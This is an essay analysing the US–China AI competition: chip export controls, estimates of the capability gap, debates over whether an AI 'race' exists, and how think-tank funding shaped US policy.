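The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have disappeared. One ranking based on users' preferences placed Kimi K3 above a model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it trailed the best American models in cyberattack tests. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on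 average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests of attacks on browser software, it never took full control of a target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

The gap seems to have narrowed even in cyber operations, though. The British institute found that two Chinese models with freely available weights, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, performed like leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 465* that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

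By late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three points behind the top American model on another combined index, Park (2026) reported in South Korea's *Electronic Times*. American companies released stronger models in November, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. The gap in months fluctuates because it depends on which side released a model last. Most of the 2026 estimates fall between four and nine months, and they cover only models the public can use.

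None of these figures measures what the controls achieved. Epoch's series starts after October 2022, so it has no earlier period for comparison. Chinese developers have also had help from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from those models. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. If the committee is right, a small gap between Chinese and American models could hide a much larger gap in the ability to develop them independently.

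### The case that the controls worked

Supporters have better evidence on computing power itself. Alperovitch quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who was well placed to know, as saying that the company's problem was never money but "the embargo on high-end chips". Alperovitch also quoted Liang's remark that DeepSeek needed twice the computing power to match foreign results, and blamed this on the lack of chips. This evidence is weaker because Liang had attributed the difference to less efficient model designs and training methods.

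China's own chips are still far behind. According to a Council on Foreign Relations media briefing, the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, was six times better than the best chip available to China. China did not plan to match it for two years. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, told Congress in June 2025 that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed.

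Chan, testifying alongside Alperovitch, blamed China's shortage of computing power on both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese companies would probably have had less computing power than American ones even if they could have bought any chip.

The controls also had gaps from the start. Nvidia quickly designed the A800 and H800 for China, slowing data transfer between chips to stay outside the rules. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. The Commerce Department banned both chips in October 2023, so DeepSeek's success is weak evidence against the stricter rules that followed.

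Smuggling also weakens the controls, though nobody has a firm total. The Wire China describes a growing body of evidence that AI chips have been diverted, although Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". TSMC may also have unknowingly made chips for Huawei. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that Buchanan was still asking Congress for tougher enforcement in July 2026. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that the Chip Security Act, a bill to make companies check where their chips end up, was on its way through Congress in April.

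Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, has a different complaint. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* reports that he told a Senate subcommittee the Biden administration had not been "decisive or rapid enough". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and benefits if they have fewer chips, but his criticism is still striking because he helped design the policy.

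### The case that they backfired

Nvidia, which has an obvious interest in opposing the controls, says they cost America billions of dollars in tax revenue and "enriched Huawei, without a single benefit in return". China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2024, although the company's sales there almost tripled because demand for AI chips grew so fast.

Independent critics make a similar argument, and the Treasury had predicted much of what they describe. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, pointed to progress throughout the Chinese chip industry. Biren, MetaX and Enflame were designing AI chips, and the manufacturer SMIC was reportedly close to making 5-nanometre chips, though TSMC had already reached 2 nanometres. The Cipher Brief adds that scarcity led Chinese developers to find ways to progress with less hardware.

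In *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra responds that the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, had already convinced Beijing that it could not depend on American technology. This addresses the claim that the 2022 rules created China's wish for its own chips, but not the claim that they gave Huawei customers. Whatever Beijing wanted, a Chinese company that could buy Nvidia's best products would have had little reason to accept inferior ones.

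Those customers won't help Huawei much if the equipment controls keep it from getting the machines it needs to fill their orders. But American toolmakers kept a large business in China after 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands adopted weaker restrictions than Washington wanted. If the controls did backfire, it was most likely because the United States cut off chips more thoroughly than the machines used to make them. The efficiency argument is weaker, because American developers can read about Chinese methods and use them on far more hardware.

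China also retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals, which its opponents could not easily replace. In 2025, these restrictions helped make the chip controls open to negotiation.

### Changes under Trump

In May 2025, the Trump administration cancelled Biden's last and widest chip rule, which covered AI chip sales worldwide. In August it lifted its own ban on selling China the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in return for 15% of the revenue. It later allowed sales of the H200, which CFR's briefing put at nine times the export control threshold. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) defended the change, arguing that individual chips matter less than infrastructure and how fast a country puts AI to use.

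Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, remained off limits. But Feith, who briefly ran technology policy on Trump's National Security Council, testified in June 2026 that the policy on advanced chips had become "less clear". The administration has also tightened some rules. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Demystifying America's Chips War With China* describes a restriction on Chinese companies that obtain American chips through subsidiaries abroad.

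The people who could have judged these trade-offs were leaving, which one former official compared to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". The White House closed the technology directorate that had designed the controls, and the Commerce bureau that enforces them lost at least 30% of its export policy and licensing staff, according to The Wire China.

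## Critics of the idea of a US–China AI race

The Biden officials who wanted the largest possible lead were motivated partly by fear that China would be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks they misread China. He concludes in his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and mostly agree. They see neither the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race nor any clear public sign that China is trying to get there first.

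*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as finding it plausible that AI will at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. He shares that premise with many of the people he criticises, and disagrees with them mainly about what China is doing.

### The charge against CSET, RAND and the commission

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues. The article mainly criticises technology companies. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI argued in 2017 that the company needed billions of dollars of public money to compete with China. He warned intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang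 of Scale AI, which has had large Pentagon contracts, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Donald Trump that America had to win the "AI War".

The article also includes CSET and RAND in a group of organisations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. It calls the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence "stacked with industry insiders" and names Matheny among the people behind the chip controls.

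Most of its evidence about China comes from official documents. The AI+ Initiative, Beijing's most comprehensive plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, support the economy and cope with demographic change. China's economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which any serious state programme to build AGI would probably need.

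The point about computing power is the most persuasive, because a government would struggle to hide the pooling of hundreds of thousands of scarce chips even if it left a sensitive goal out of its plans. The article's investment comparison is weaker. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, raised about $2 billion through its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI, but this gap may only mean that Zhipu could not raise more.

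Some evidence points the other way. China's latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", a cautious commitment but a change from its earlier silence on the subject. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Hannas, of CSET, told Congress in 2023 that the subjects of his testimony, including China's progress toward AGI, had "fascinated—and terrified" him for decades.

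Chinese developers have since become more open about their ambitions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to train itself fully and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI improving itself "a very plain idea". It also describes a November 2026 warning in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Some readers may take this as the journal's own view. The journal did not call for a slowdown, but the warning is hard to reconcile with the claim that Beijing thinks of AI only as a new kind of electricity.

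The critics seem right about the Chinese government's priorities so far, but less so about the companies. Their argument also weakens the case for chip controls less than it first appears to, because an American official can accept that Beijing mainly wants economic growth and still not want to sell the Chinese army the best chips.

### Matheny's own language

In the Transformer article, Wang, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and several others talk about beating China. The article does not quote Matheny, but includes him because of the jobs he held and the people he worked with.

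In his 2019 interview with Georgetown University, Matheny talked about competing but never used the word "race". He asked how the United States could compete effectively "while also cooperating internationally on issues of safety and security and ethics". His later wariness of a crash programme to build more capable AI is consistent with this. Not using the word doesn't rule out supporting a race, however, and Matheny defended chip controls meant to give the United States as large a lead as possible.

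The commission wrote more bluntly that the United States "must win the AI competition", which frames AI development as a race. As a member, Matheny shares responsibility for that sentence, though he did not write the report alone.

RAND's output under Matheny is harder to classify because it includes arguments on both sides. Amodei credited a RAND draft for his "entente strategy", in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly while denying their rivals chips. But Rendall and colleagues also draw on a 2025 RAND collection in which Miles Brundage warned that unbridled AI competition "invites disaster". In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argued that faster AGI development could make the world more stable.

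The idea of a race also predates CSET. Transformer's own account begins in 2017, when China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), published a year before CSET opened, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. They thought the talk partly reflected real changes in strategy, including China's announcement. CSET's staff may still have made the idea more respectable or helped turn it into policy.

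### Ding's argument about diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has a different criticism of how Americans assess China. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee to distinguish a country's capacity to innovate from its capacity for diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. He argued that, judged by diffusion, China is "far from being a science and technology superpower".

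The reasoning depends on AI being a general-purpose technology. A better battery mostly helps companies that make things with batteries, but AI could make almost any business more productive. Most of those gains come only when ordinary factories, hospitals and offices use it, which may require new software, trained staff and different ways of working. A country could therefore build the best model and gain less from it than a rival that used a slightly worse one throughout its economy.

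Ding testified in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, so he had little direct evidence of how quickly Chinese businesses would adopt language models and relied on evidence from similar technologies. Delaney reports in *China's adoption of AI isn't as great as Washington fears* that Ding told senators China lagged far behind America in adopting cloud computing and industrial software. He therefore thought US analysts overestimated China's ability to deploy AI. He called China's slow adoption a "diffusion deficit", according to CISO2CISO, a security news site. He recommended an open system of innovation even if some American intellectual property leaked to China, because he thought a "Fortress America" would hold back American progress for little gain.

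Ding's criticism is fair for much of CSET's early work. Matheny's plan for comparing countries relied on investment, publications, data and hardware, which measure the effort put into AI better than its use. But CSET's study of military contracts covered purchases by Chinese units, which are a form of adoption. Its study of Chinese chokepoints even supports Ding's argument, because one problem it described was that university breakthroughs never reached a factory.

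The weakness in Ding's case is the comparison with older technologies. Industrial software is expensive and has to fit a particular factory, while an office worker can start using a language model on a phone in a few minutes. AI could spread quickly, at least for simpler tasks, in a country that was slow to adopt cloud computing.

Diffusion also matters less for some of the dangers that worry security officials. A military hacking unit can use an exceptionally good model even if the rest of the economy does not. Ding's measure is better for judging China's economic strength over the next 20 years than for judging what its hackers could do next year.

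### Chan's several races

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks China is competing hard, but mostly toward different goals. He argued this in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* in March 2026 and in testimony to a House committee the following month. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) wrote that China's AI industry concentrates on making AI cheaper to run, getting people to use it and building it into physical products.

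Chinese laboratories work on efficiency largely because they have to. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the model for each piece of text. DeepSeek and Moonshot have also developed versions of attention, the mechanism that relates parts of a text to one another, that use fewer computing resources. Another method, quantisation, stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model needs less memory. American developers use such methods too, but Chan thinks they are more central to Chinese research.

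Chan's evidence on adoption is mainly the popularity of models that anyone can download. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. Alibaba's Qwen has become more popular than Meta's Llama, which used to be the standard choice. Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for its customer service agent. American companies still earn far more from their models.

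China's manufacturing strengths help it most with physical products. Unitree, a Chinese company, said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and local governments have set up laboratories where human operators produce training data for robots. A new $138 billion state venture capital fund also targets the field. Americans nevertheless lead in self-driving cars and have some of the best models for controlling robots. Brookings's summary of a June 2026 podcast with Chan put the United States ahead in software and AI agents, and China ahead in physical AI.

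Chan and Ding are mostly measuring different things, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. Downloads on Hugging Face show that developers around the world like Chinese models, but they are weak evidence of whether a Chinese furniture factory uses one. The Chinese government may also be pushing AI adoption so hard because Chinese businesses have been slow at it.

CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds it unclear whether China has any advantage in diffusion, because surveys of AI use in the two countries contradict each other and their results depend on what counts as adoption. Chan has shown that China wants to win on adoption but has not yet shown that it is ahead.

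Citing Chan to show that China isn't racing for AGI raises another difficulty, because he attributes China's approach partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of chips and money. The chip controls may therefore have helped produce the restraint that critics cite as evidence against the fears that motivated the controls. If Chinese laboratories could buy as many Nvidia chips as they wanted, some might well copy the American approach.

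Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the AI+ plan closely matches how the Communist Party imagined AI six years earlier, as a tool for its economic, political and social goals. That was before the 2022 US chip export controls, so the match suggests that the government's priorities are mostly its own rather than a response to the controls, though it doesn't show what the companies would do with more chips.

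Chan still wants the United States to compete and its models to stay ahead. He supports selective export controls, especially to keep American technology from China's military. He would put more effort into electricity supply, freely available American models and computing power for universities. He also thinks the two countries should consider common safety protocols, which is close to what Matheny said in 2019.

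### Open Philanthropy's money

In October 2023 Politico published an investigation of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had paid for most of CSET. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that the foundation was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon wrote that the network was pushing policymakers to put an AI apocalypse at the top of their agenda, which could crowd out other worries and benefit leading AI companies. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation for Fortune, named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies with ties to the foundation.

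The sums were large for think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding at the time. RAND, which Matheny had joined in July 2022, received $5.5 million for work on AI risk in April 2023 and another $10 million for biosecurity in May, according to Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), citing Politico.

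Open Philanthropy replied that the Horizon Institute, which ran the fellowships, was a separate organisation. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, said it "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Horizon denied pursuing particular policies through the programme or screening applicants for ideology. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Those numbers make a partisan motive unlikely, but concern about AI catastrophe can appeal to both parties.

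Ben Buchanan stayed on Georgetown's payroll when he moved from CSET to the White House, and the government reimbursed the university every month. Open Philanthropy's money had helped to build CSET but did not pay for his time in government.

Politico's charge also differs from Transformer's, since someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to slow down rather than speed up to beat China. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, thinks that a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI became a concern about China in particular in 2021 and 2022, and that this led to the October 2022 controls. His account is plausible, since several of the people involved cared about both, but it doesn't show that the funder asked for that result.

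CSET's publications are the best evidence that its conclusions were not predetermined. An organisation that wanted to frighten Washington would have had little reason to publish an estimate of Chinese AI spending far below the figure already in circulation, or to advise against broad controls on AI software. Transformer's article criticising CSET and RAND also counts against the view that funders dictate conclusions, since it discloses that Transformer's main funder is also Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

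This doesn't refute Politico's point about other worries. A foundation can influence policy by choosing which subjects get $97 million, even if it never sees a draft. CSET's researchers were free to conclude that a Chinese threat was exaggerated, but they were still writing about AI and national security, which left the officials who read their work less time for other subjects.

### Evidence and alarm in Washington

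Like CSET's analysts, Sheehan works from Chinese plans and official publications. He fears that American policymakers have an increasingly unrealistic picture of China's AI priorities, a concern much like Matheny's original complaint that officials knew too little. The two sides disagree largely about how to interpret the documents and how much weight to give them. For example, a plan to put AI into every factory can reassure someone who worries about superintelligence but alarm someone who worries about industrial power.

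Better evidence has not always calmed officials in Washington. CSET's 2019 spending estimate gave journalists a reason to doubt the arms race, but the commission issued its warning about China 15 months later. Wang later told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI, although CSET had found that the two governments' research spending was of the same order of magnitude. CSET's study of military contracts also gave worried officials evidence to cite, because it concluded that China's army probably spent about as much on AI as America's.

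DeepSeek's R1 made a much bigger impression than any of these studies. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, recall that within days of R1's release Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Americans then used it to argue for very different policies. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, thought it justified cancelling Biden's executive order on AI. Amodei argued in an essay on DeepSeek and export controls that companies in democracies must have better models than China's.

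The president's position has not been consistent either. Rendall and colleagues note that in September 2026 Trump was still saying that whoever won AI would win. Two months later he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that China's published record of the meeting is short and gives little further detail about what Xi agreed to.
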